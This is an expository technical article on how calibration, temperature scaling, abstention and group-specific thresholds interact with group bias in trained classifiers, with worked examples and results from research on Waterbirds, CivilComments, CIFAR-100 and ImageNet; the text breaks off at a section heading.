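# How calibration, abstention and group-specific thresholds interact with bias in a trained classifier

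## What can be changed after a classifier is trained

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an e-mail as spam or not spam, an X-ray as pneumonia or no pneumonia, or an online comment as toxic or acceptable. Developers train it on examples labelled with answers, adjusting a model's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match those answers. The trained classifier is often more accurate for some kinds of people or input than for others. Retraining can help, but it requires data, money and access to the parameters, and many organisations that run a classifier lack at least one of these.

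Adjusting a trained classifier's outputs takes fewer resources than changing its parameters. The trained classifier is then called the *base model*, and a change to its outputs is a *post-hoc adjustment*. Three adjustments are common: rescaling the probabilities that the model attaches to its answers (calibration), withholding the answers with the lowest probabilities (abstention), and applying different cut-offs to different groups (group-specific thresholds). Each can correct some of the errors that fall on a badly served group but has no effect on others. Which errors it can correct depends on how much information is available to the adjustment and how training has already affected the model's probabilities.

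### From a case to a decision

For example, a neural network that filters toxic comments computes two raw numbers for each comment, the *logits*, one for "toxic" and one for "acceptable". A larger logit means stronger support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the logits are 1.39 for "toxic" and 0 for "acceptable", the exponentials are about 4 and 1, so the probability of "toxic" is about 4/5, or 0.80. With two classes, this probability depends only on d, the "toxic" logit minus the "acceptable" logit, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

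The *score*, p, is the probability of the positive class (here "toxic"). The classifier makes its decision by comparing the score with a threshold, usually 0.5. *Confidence* is the probability of the answer the model has chosen, which with two classes is the larger of p and 1 − p. Comments with scores of 0.80 and 0.20 both get an answer at 0.80 confidence, "toxic" for the first and "acceptable" for the second. The distinction matters because group-specific thresholds act on the score, while abstention acts on confidence.

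A *group* is the set of cases that share an attribute such as race, sex, language or, for comments, the mention of an identity. A group's *base rate* is the share of its cases that truly belong to the positive class.

### Calibration, ranking and coverage

A model is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if it gives 100 answers with 0.8 confidence each, 80 should be right (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). A single case can't confirm or refute such a probability, just as a forecast of a 70% chance of rain can be judged only over many days with the same forecast (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022, *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*).

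The standard summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the answers into M bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence. In 2017 Guo and colleagues measured values typically between 4 and 10% on the image and text classifiers of the time. The figure depends somewhat on the number of bins, and binning tends to understate the true error. A larger problem when comparing groups is that each bin mixes them together, so overconfidence about one group can cancel underconfidence about another.

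*Ranking* is the order in which scores or confidences place the cases, regardless of their numerical values. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under the curve, the *AUROC*, measures ranking and equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The same measure works for confidence, with right and wrong answers in place of positives and negatives.

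A model can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and vice versa. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). A model that gives all its right answers 0.99 and all its wrong answers 0.98 ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

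When a classifier can abstain, its *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and its *selective risk* is the error rate on those cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that has lower confidence in all its errors than in any correct answer. An ideal model with 80% accuracy could answer 80% of cases without a mistake. Real models fall short, partly because they make *confident errors*, wrong answers with confidence high enough to pass the threshold.

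### How training produces group errors

Standard training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average loss over all n training examples, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a bad prediction of the label yᵢ from the input xᵢ. A group with 2% of the examples supplies 2% of the terms in that average. If the model cannot fit every group well, fitting a small group badly therefore raises the average loss less than fitting a large group equally badly.

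Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, with most waterbirds on water. The background is a *spurious correlation*, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

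The experiments partly separate two causes of this failure. In the run just described, the network had fitted every group in the training set almost perfectly, so it failed on the worst group because it did not generalise from scarce data. When a strong penalty on large parameters kept the network from memorising its training set, ERM fitted the worst group poorly even in training. Accuracy on that group was 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while the average was still 95.7%.

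More capable starting models have not stopped classifiers from associating identity with toxicity. *UNMASK* (2026) reports ERM results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. Worst-group accuracy was about 59% with the language model BERT and about 56% with its more heavily pretrained successor, RoBERTa. In the same experiments, better pretraining did help with a different shortcut, word overlap between two sentences.

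Labels are another source of group errors, and a harder one to deal with, because training and all the measures above treat the recorded label as the truth. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the disparity already in the data from the disparity a model adds. In its example, the data record 20% of women and 70% of men as doctors. One model reproduces these rates, while another amplifies the difference by predicting 15% and 80%. Calibration within each group brings the average predicted probability back to the recorded rate. It cannot determine whether the recorded rate is itself a fair target, a question hospitals face in practice.

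Two alternatives to ERM change what training minimises:

- *Reweighting* keeps the average but multiplies each example's loss by a weight, larger for rarer groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, uses N/(G × n_g), where N is the number of examples, G the number of groups and n_g the size of the example's group, with a cap of 50. Apart from the cap, every group then has the same total weight.
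- *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss of whichever group currently does worst, max_g L_g. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues each group has a weight q_g. After each batch the algorithm multiplies q_g by e^(ηL_g), with η a small step size, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the parameters accordingly. Groups with high loss gain influence as training goes on.

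Suppose group A makes up 80% of the data and has a loss of 0.30, while group B makes up 20% and has a loss of 0.90. The ERM objective is then 0.42, the reweighted objective 0.60 and the group DRO objective 0.90. A parameter change that lowers A's loss to 0.25 and raises B's to 1.00 improves the ERM objective to 0.40, but worsens the reweighted objective to 0.625 and the group DRO objective to 1.00. If A's loss fell to 0.10 instead, with B's still rising to 1.00, the reweighted objective would also improve and only the group DRO objective would worsen.

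On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues obtained worst-group accuracies of 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with reweighting and 91.4% with group DRO, after tuning each. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model has to recognise contradiction or entailment, reweighting did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Group DRO requires group labels for the training examples, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes in describing its baselines, but it does not require them for new cases after training.

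### The three adjustments as procedures

**Temperature scaling** is the most common form of recalibration. It divides all the base model's logits z by a single number T, the temperature, so that the new probabilities are softmax(z/T). To choose T, the operator runs the model on labelled cases that were not used in training and picks the value that gives the lowest *log loss*, the average of −ln(probability assigned to the true class). The operator then uses the same T for every case. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. As T grows without limit, confidence falls towards 1/K for K classes, which is 0.5 for two.

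Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that fitting temperature scaling is a convex problem in the single parameter 1/T, so a simple search finds the best value. They also prove that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same answer as using the logits, so a customer who sees only a model's probabilities can still recalibrate it. If the held-out cases contain no errors, the fit drives T towards zero and confidence towards 1. This is a real risk when fitting a temperature to a small group, and one safeguard is to forbid values of T below 1.

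*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used a single temperature per model to remove each model's overall over- or underconfidence before comparing model families. A single temperature does not generally remove differences in calibration between groups within one model.

With **abstention**, also known as selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence is at least a threshold τ. If a person or another system takes over the unanswered cases, this is called *deferral*. Many operators start from a target coverage, such as 80%, and use held-out data to find the τ that achieves it. Rabanser and Papernot estimate that actual coverage misses the target by an amount on the order of √(c(1 − c)/m) for coverage c and m held-out cases. At 80% coverage, that is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and nearly 6 with 50.

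**Group-specific thresholds** replace the common cut-off with a separate one, t_g, for each group g. A case from group g counts as positive if its score exceeds t_g. The operator has to choose what the thresholds should achieve. Surana tries values between 0.1 and 0.9 on validation data and keeps the one that brings a group's error rate closest to the error rate on comments that mention no identity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, choose thresholds that give each group the same true positive rate or, under the stricter condition of equalised odds, the same false positive rate as well. Both approaches require the operator to know the group of each new case when classifying it. Group DRO does not require this, and law or privacy may rule it out.

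### Two groups with the same confidence

In a small example, group A makes up 80% of cases, and the base model classifies about 85% of them correctly. Group B makes up the other 20%, and the model classifies about 60% of them correctly. The model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every answer in both groups.

Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80. All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model is overconfident about B by 20 percentage points and underconfident about A by 5. Gupta and Ramdas give a more extreme example, in which answers for both halves of a population have 0.6 confidence, but 20% are right in one half and all are right in the other. The ECE is again zero. Real classifiers show milder versions of this mismatch, including the toxicity model that Surana trained by ERM.

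A single temperature T cannot help. When all answers share one confidence value, log loss is lowest where that value equals accuracy. The shared value already equals accuracy over the whole population, so the best T is 1, which leaves the confidence unchanged.

A separate temperature for each group, as Brahmbhatt and colleagues propose, does better. A confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a logit difference of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. Group B's confidence should be 0.60, which corresponds to ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405, so its temperature is T = 1.386/0.405 ≈ 3.4. The same calculation for group A gives T ≈ 0.80.

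| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Original confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best temperature | 0.80 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Confidence with separate temperatures | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.80 on average |
| Error rate with separate temperatures | 15% | 40% | 20% |

The confidences are now correct for both groups, and therefore for the whole population. Calibration within every group implies calibration overall, but the example shows that the reverse is not true. B's error rate (bottom row) is still 40% after the adjustment, because the people in B get the same answers as before, with more accurate confidences.

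Before the adjustment, all the confidences were equal, so with any confidence threshold the classifier would answer either every case or none. Now, with a threshold of 0.70, it answers all of A and none of B. Coverage is 80%, and selective risk falls from 20% to 15%. A perfect ranking would bring it to zero at that coverage. Whether B is better off depends entirely on who or what handles the deferred cases, and if nobody does, B gets no service instead of poor service.

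### What score and group alone can alter

Hardt and colleagues call a repair of this kind a *derived predictor*. Its output depends only on the score and the group, and perhaps a random number, so it cannot use the comment, the scan or the application itself. If two people in the same group have the same score, and the base model is right about one and wrong about the other, a derived predictor can treat them differently only by chance. Most of the limits of post-hoc adjustment follow from this restriction.

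For temperature scaling with two classes, the new score is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). Dividing d by a positive number never changes its sign, so each score stays on the same side of 0.5, and decisions and accuracy at that threshold don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among recalibration methods that are linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that always preserves accuracy for any number of classes.

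With two classes, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of cases by confidence, because it is a strictly increasing map. The most confident 70% of cases are therefore the same before and after scaling, with the same errors among them. Selective risk at any given coverage is unchanged, and so is the AUROC. The same holds for any strictly increasing map of confidence.

Temperature scaling changes which cases a fixed cut-off selects. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75, so an operator who keeps an abstention threshold of 0.90 will answer fewer cases. The operator may see fewer errors and attribute this to the calibration, but raising the threshold to about 0.988 on the original confidences would have selected exactly the same cases.

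The argument is easy to misapply because it holds only for the quantity in which the map is increasing. Platt scaling, an older method related to temperature scaling, adds a constant b to the rescaled logit difference. This preserves the order of scores but not necessarily the order of confidences. If two comments have d = 1.0 and d = −1.2, the classifier is more confident about the second. Adding b = 0.5 changes the values to 1.5 and −0.7, which makes it more confident about the first. Some decisions with probabilities near 0.5 also flip.

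With three or more classes, even plain temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher confidence, because confidence also depends on the logits of the runner-up classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The first case has the higher confidence at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the second does at T = 3 (0.428 against 0.411). Such swaps require rather particular logits, and the measured gains for abstention are small.

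Temperature scaling also cannot lower a two-class model's confidence below 0.5, because the model still predicts the more probable class. If a model is right about some group only 40% of the time, the best temperature for that group is infinite, which brings confidence down to 0.5 and still leaves the model overconfident by 10 points. Reversing its predictions for that group, which is a different adjustment, would do more good than any rescaling.

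Using a separate temperature for each group preserves the order of cases by confidence within a group but can change it between groups. If a case from A has confidence 0.75 and a case from B has 0.80, the temperatures in the table change these to about 0.80 and 0.60. An abstention system then answers more cases from A and fewer from B. Because the order within B is unchanged, the selective risk at any given coverage within B also stays the same.

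Changing a threshold changes the classifier's decisions, unlike changing a temperature. Each group has its own ROC curve, determined by the base model and the data, and a threshold picks a point on it. Lowering the threshold finds more of the actual positives but also produces more false positives, and raising it does the opposite. For example, suppose the model scores 100 comments from group B, giving 50 of them 0.80, of which 30 are toxic, and the other 50 0.20, of which 20 are toxic. With a threshold between those scores, the model classifies 60 of them correctly, as before.

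| Threshold for B | Toxic comments missed | Acceptable comments flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

No threshold gives fewer than 40 errors. Choosing randomly between two thresholds only averages their results, so it can't do better either. For example, using 0.1 for half the cases and 0.5 for the other half would give, on average, 10 missed toxic comments and 35 comments wrongly flagged. An operator who regards a missed toxic comment as far worse than a wrongly flagged one may still have good reason to move the threshold, but in doing so the operator is choosing which errors B should bear.

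Group-specific thresholds can fully correct the error that arises when one group's scores are shifted by a constant. Hardt and colleagues construct a score that is the same for two groups except that one group's values are higher by a constant. Thresholds that differ by the same constant give both groups identical error rates, because the groups have the same ROC curve and a shared threshold only placed them at different points on it. Surana notes that a group threshold for toxicity scores can likewise repair only a uniform shift. If the model instead gives most of a group's harmless comments low scores and a few of them very high scores, those few lie among the truly toxic comments and no threshold separates them.

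Raising a group's curve requires a better score, which can come from new inputs or new training. The training can be limited. DFR, for example, keeps a network trained by ERM and retrains only its last layer, on a subset with equal numbers from each group. *UNMASK* cites an earlier result in which DFR, using hand-labelled groups, reached 70.1% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. This is about 11 points above *UNMASK*'s own ERM result with BERT.

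## How training shapes confidence in image classifiers

Abstention works well only if a model has lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Temperature scaling barely changes how a model's answers rank by confidence, which depends mostly on training. Image classifiers show this clearly because researchers have trained the same networks in several ways and compared the results. The effect of training is visible in average performance, even without comparing groups.

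### The gap below a perfect ordering

An ideal classifier makes no mistakes until its coverage c exceeds its overall accuracy a. Beyond that point, every additional case it accepts is an error, so its accuracy on the accepted cases is a/c. For example, if overall accuracy is 80%, the highest possible accuracy on the accepted cases at 90% coverage is 0.80/0.90 ≈ 89%.

Rabanser and Papernot define the *selective classification gap* as the distance between this ceiling and a real model's accuracy on the cases it accepts. The average gap over all coverage levels is the *excess area under the risk–coverage curve* (E-AURC). A value of 0.05 means the model's accuracy is on average 5 percentage points below the ceiling.

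They trace the gap to five sources. The first is label noise, which arises because some images are ambiguous and even the best possible classifier would sometimes get them wrong. The second is that the network may have too little capacity to represent the best rule. The third is ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. The fourth is sampling error, which arises because operators set thresholds and measure accuracy on finite data, and which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test cases. The fifth combines imperfect optimisation with *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the cases the model is later used on.

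For example, suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each image in one half of a dataset and a 65% chance on each image in the other half. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the ceiling at 50% coverage is 100%. Accepting the better half gives 95% accuracy, while accepting half the images at random gives 80%, which is 20 points below the ceiling. Ranking error accounts for 15 of those points, which a better confidence measure could recover. The other 5 would remain even if the operator ranked the images perfectly by the model's chance of being right. In real models the sources of the gap overlap, since a larger network usually improves both the ranking and the answers.

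Rabanser and Papernot varied several of these sources separately. Accuracy on accepted cases was lower on images whose labels human annotators disagreed about. It also fell further below the ceiling as the researchers corrupted test images more heavily with blur, noise and simulated weather. Under such corruption, abstention no longer isolates the easy cases, and more of the accepted answers are confident errors.

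Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, showed a similar pattern on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. The researchers sorted questions by how well humans and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that are hard but have clear answers.

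### Rescaling compared with re-ranking

CIFAR-100 is a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Rabanser and Papernot used it to compare four sources of confidence on three networks: a small convolutional network (CNN), the larger ResNet-18 and the still larger WideResNet-50. The baseline was plain softmax confidence, and the second option was the same confidence after temperature scaling. The other two change the training:

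- *Self-adaptive training* starts with the given labels and later replaces them with a running mixture of the labels and the network's own predictions. The version in this comparison also has an extra "abstain" class.
- A *deep ensemble* averages the probabilities of several networks, here five, that differ in their random starting parameters.

The full results are in Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments. Lower is better for both measures.

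| Network | Measure | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Average gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Average gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Average gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

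Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the small CNN's calibration error but barely changed the gap. The ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than the temperature-scaled network but a much smaller gap. Replacing the small CNN with a ResNet-18 reduced the gap more than any change of confidence measure did.

Ensembles re-rank cases because their member networks give different probabilities for some of them. Suppose all five networks in an ensemble give "dog" a probability of 0.90 for one image. For a second image, four again give 0.90, but the fifth gives 0.05. Each of the first four networks ranks the two images equally, but the ensemble averages the five probabilities and gives the images 0.90 and 0.73. This method requires five training runs, so it isn't available to someone who has only a finished model.

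The finished network still contains some of the missing information. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to use a ResNet-18's internal features to predict whether its answer would be wrong. On CIFAR-100, this predictor gained a large advantage over the ResNet's own confidence as training went on, with or without temperature scaling. It gained almost none over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On photographs of 196 car models, only the ensemble left little room for improvement. An operator who can access the features could therefore improve the ranking without retraining the base model, which a rule based only on score and group cannot do.

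Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, attribute the gains of leading abstention methods to training that makes the classifier generalise better. They found that the classifier's own scores were a better basis for deciding when to abstain than the special mechanisms those methods add.

The average gap is a disputed measure. Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that selective risk suits a single threshold and should not be averaged over many. When very few cases are accepted, one error produces a very high error rate. With 1,000 cases, an error at the top of the confidence ranking adds about eleven times as much to the average as an error in the middle. Their alternative counts accepted errors as a share of all cases, which reduces the ratio to about two. The choice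 of measure could change how much better an ensemble looks, but it can't make temperature scaling look much better, because temperature scaling barely changes the ranking on which both measures depend.

### Why some recalibration makes abstention worse

The table shows tiny changes under temperature scaling because, with more than two classes, it can occasionally swap the order of two images ranked by confidence. A higher temperature strengthens distant rivals (classes that score far below the top class) proportionally more than close ones, so an image with many distant rivals can lose more confidence than one with a single close rival. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling changed the average gap by at most 0.001 and did not always improve it.

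Histogram binning can make abstention less effective. It sorts cases into intervals by confidence and gives every case in an interval the same new value, the accuracy measured there. The new probabilities may be well calibrated, but the original order within each interval is lost. If 60% of cases fall into the top interval and 93% of those answers are right, they all receive 0.93. An operator who wants to answer only 30% of cases then has to choose among them arbitrarily and can expect 93% accuracy, even if the original scores would have picked out a more accurate half.

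Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class's logit. It can change the confidence ranking a great deal, but it is fitted to produce good probabilities, which doesn't specifically reward separating right answers from wrong ones. With 100 classes, it has 200 numbers to fit, compared with one for temperature scaling. Rabanser's thesis listed binning and vector scaling among the ways to improve a ranking. The October 2025 conference paper reversed this advice, citing experiments from 2024 in which both methods consistently lowered the AUROC of confidence.

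### Label smoothing

A common training technique can damage the ranking before any post-hoc adjustment begins. Ordinary training gives the labelled class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. *Label smoothing* takes a share α of that target and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The loss for one example is

−Σₖ [(1 − α)yₖ + α/K] ln πₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise, and πₖ is the model's probability for class k. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the labelled class has a target of 0.9001 and each of the others 0.0001. The technique discourages extreme probabilities and often improves accuracy. It can also improve calibration, since most networks are overconfident.

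In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested how label smoothing affects abstention. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and another network to label every pixel of the street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset. For each network, they varied only the smoothing strength, α, between runs, and they left out other techniques that alter the labels.

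Smoothing gave slightly fewer errors at high coverage, but as coverage fell the smoothed models quickly became worse than the others. Larger values of α did more harm. When the researchers allowed only 1% errors among accepted ImageNet answers, every smoothed model had close to zero coverage. In one Cityscapes scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road, but the smoothed network was extremely confident about that area and the other was much less certain.

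Xia and colleagues argue that the harm comes from imperfect fitting, and they explain it through the gradients that drive training. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would rank cases exactly as before, because smoothing lowers the target for every likely class by the same rule.

Let qₖ be the true probability of class k for a given image. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to logit k is πₖ − qₖ in ordinary training and πₖ − (1 − α)qₖ − α/K with smoothing. The difference is

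α(qₖ − 1/K)

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so smoothing adds a downward push that grows with qₖ, the true probability of the class. For the class the model has chosen, qₖ is the probability that the model is right. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push on the top logit is about 0.095 if the answer has a 95% chance of being right, but only 0.030 if it has a 30% chance. Two answers with the same confidence can have different chances of being right when the network fits one image better than the other. Smoothing then lowers confidence more in the answer that is more likely to be right.

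The same formula applies to the other logits. If the model answers "dog" for an image that almost certainly shows a wolf, the "wolf" logit gets the strongest push, which favours the wrong answer compared with ordinary training.

Among ImageNet answers with the same softmax confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50 had higher top logits for wrong answers than for right ones. Without smoothing, the top logits were distributed similarly for both. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't rule out other contributing causes.

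If uneven fitting is the problem, unfamiliar images should make it worse. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of answers.

| Training | Photographs accepted | Errors among them | Sketches accepted | Errors among them | Error rate on all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) | 1.8% |
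| α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) | 5.2% |
| α = 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) | 8.5% |
| α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) | 10.0% |

With the strongest label smoothing, the models accepted about twice as many sketches as without it and made almost nine times as many errors on them. But smoothing improved accuracy over the whole mixture, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have preferred it. The problem may also affect anyone who downloads a trained model. Label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention using it, and Xia and colleagues found that many of the public models with poor abstention were trained with it.

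Label smoothing may also help explain a disagreement about whether calibration helps abstention. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022) that calibration can make abstention worse. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv studied 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers in *What Can we Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) and found that temperature scaling can improve abstention. The calibration methods Zhu and colleagues tested included label smoothing and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Both methods change what the network learns. Temperature scaling leaves the trained network unchanged and only occasionally changes which of two images gets the higher confidence, so the findings are compatible.

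### Undoing the damage after training

*Logit normalisation* can recover much of what label smoothing costs. The operator leaves the model's answers alone but replaces softmax confidence with the top logit divided by the overall size of the logits:

max(v) / (Σₖ |vₖ|^p)^(1/p)

Here v is the list of logits after subtracting their mean. The operator tries several values of the exponent p on held-out labelled cases and keeps the one that gives the best abstention.

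Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, whereas the normalised value also depends on how large the leading logits are. If only two logits matter, the pairs (4, 2) and (8, 6) both give a softmax confidence of 0.88. With p = 2, their normalised values are 4/√20 = 0.89 and 8/√100 = 0.80, so the pair with the larger logits ranks lower. In a smoothed model, wrong answers tend to have larger top logits than right answers with the same softmax confidence, so normalisation moves the errors down the ranking.

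Xia and colleagues prove this effect for positive logits. Real logits can also be negative, but in the networks they tested, the large positive logits dominated and the mean was already close to zero. Normalisation greatly improved abstention in the smoothed models, and they kept their advantage in accuracy at full coverage. It did little for models trained without smoothing, where the size of the top logit carries almost no extra information about errors. An operator who doesn't know how a model was trained can compare confidence scores with and without normalisation on held-out cases and keep the better one.

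Unlike temperature scaling, this post-hoc adjustment works by changing the ranking. A customer can apply it without access to the model's parameters if they receive the probabilities of all the classes, rather than only the top answer and its probability. Taking the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracting the mean logarithm gives the same centred logits. The normalised value is not a probability, so an operator who needs calibrated confidence has to fit an increasing map to it afterwards, which preserves the new ranking.

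### Abstaining to improve calibration

Abstention can also improve calibration. In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) fit a recalibration map together with a small network that decides which cases to reject. This network uses the base model's internal features, but the base model stays fixed. The training loss penalises inaccurate confidence on the accepted cases and any departure from the target coverage.

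Fitting a temperature and a rejection rule together helps when part of the data needs a different temperature from the rest. A single temperature can't suit both parts, and rejecting cases doesn't correct the confidence of those that remain. Zollo and colleagues construct a case in which joint fitting can remove calibration error completely, while using either method alone, or fitting one after the other, leaves some. They also tested four coverage levels on ImageNet and four on a tumour-detection task, using held-out data similar to the test data. Joint fitting had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than every recalibration method without rejection in seven of the eight comparisons.

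They also tested the method under distribution shift on two tasks, identifying genetic treatments from microscope images of cells (RxRx1) and classifying corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Figures for the two methods with abstention are averages over coverage from 50% to 100%.

| Method | Cells: ECE | Cells: accuracy | Corrupted images: ECE | Corrupted images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.308 | 27.4% | 0.071 | 43.8% |
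| Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 27.4% | 0.041 | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, then abstention by confidence | 0.071 | 35.3% | 0.048 | 55.3% |
| Joint selection and recalibration | 0.039 | 21.8% | 0.026 | 50.0% |

On the cell images, joint fitting improved calibration but made the accepted answers less accurate than the model's answers overall. The rejecting network tended to discard high-confidence cases, which were also more often right. Zollo and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 confidence to two cases, but one has a 99% chance of being right and the other has a 70% chance. A system built for calibration keeps the second. That suits a doctor who will weigh the stated probability against other evidence. For an operator who needs as many correct labels as possible, abstention by confidence was better on both tasks, despite its higher calibration error.

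## Abstention by classifiers that learned spurious correlations

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2021, tested abstention on five datasets, each with a misleading cue. Withholding the classifier's doubtful answers raised average accuracy on every dataset, but accuracy on the worst group lagged behind and in one case fell steadily. The expectation that a badly served group should gain the most from abstention, because it has more errors, assumes that low confidence picks out errors equally well in every group.

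### Five datasets with a misleading cue

The researchers formed one group for each combination of label and cue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour (blond or not) and the cue is gender, because blond hair is correlated with being female in the data. A network that infers hair colour partly from gender does well on blond women and non-blond men, but badly on blond men.

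| Dataset | Label | Misleading cue | Smallest training group | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | Blond men | 0.9% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion or not | Support device | Effusion, no device | 4.9% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic, with mention | 0.9% |
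| MultiNLI | Entailed, neutral or contradictory | Negation words | Entailed, with negation | 0.7% |

In the X-ray dataset, the diagnosis is pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a network can learn to look for the drain instead of the fluid. Jones and colleagues strengthened this correlation by selecting training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them. The worst group, patients with an effusion but no device, includes people whose illness nobody has yet found or treated, and a detector would be most useful for them.

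The team trained all the models by ERM, using a ResNet-50 for the two photograph collections, a DenseNet-121 for the X-rays and BERT for the two text datasets. They then raised one confidence threshold for all groups and plotted accuracy on the answered cases against coverage.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell as coverage fell, which means the network's more confident answers about that group were more often wrong. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. According to the researchers' summary for the Stanford AI Lab, it never gained more than 10 points on these datasets before coverage became too low for reliable estimates. On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% at full coverage to 75% at 50% coverage, but accuracy for the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

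The researchers found the same patterns when they used *Monte Carlo dropout* instead of softmax confidence, though it performed slightly worse. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network many times with random parts switched off and treats variation between the runs as uncertainty.

### How a threshold can remove mostly right answers

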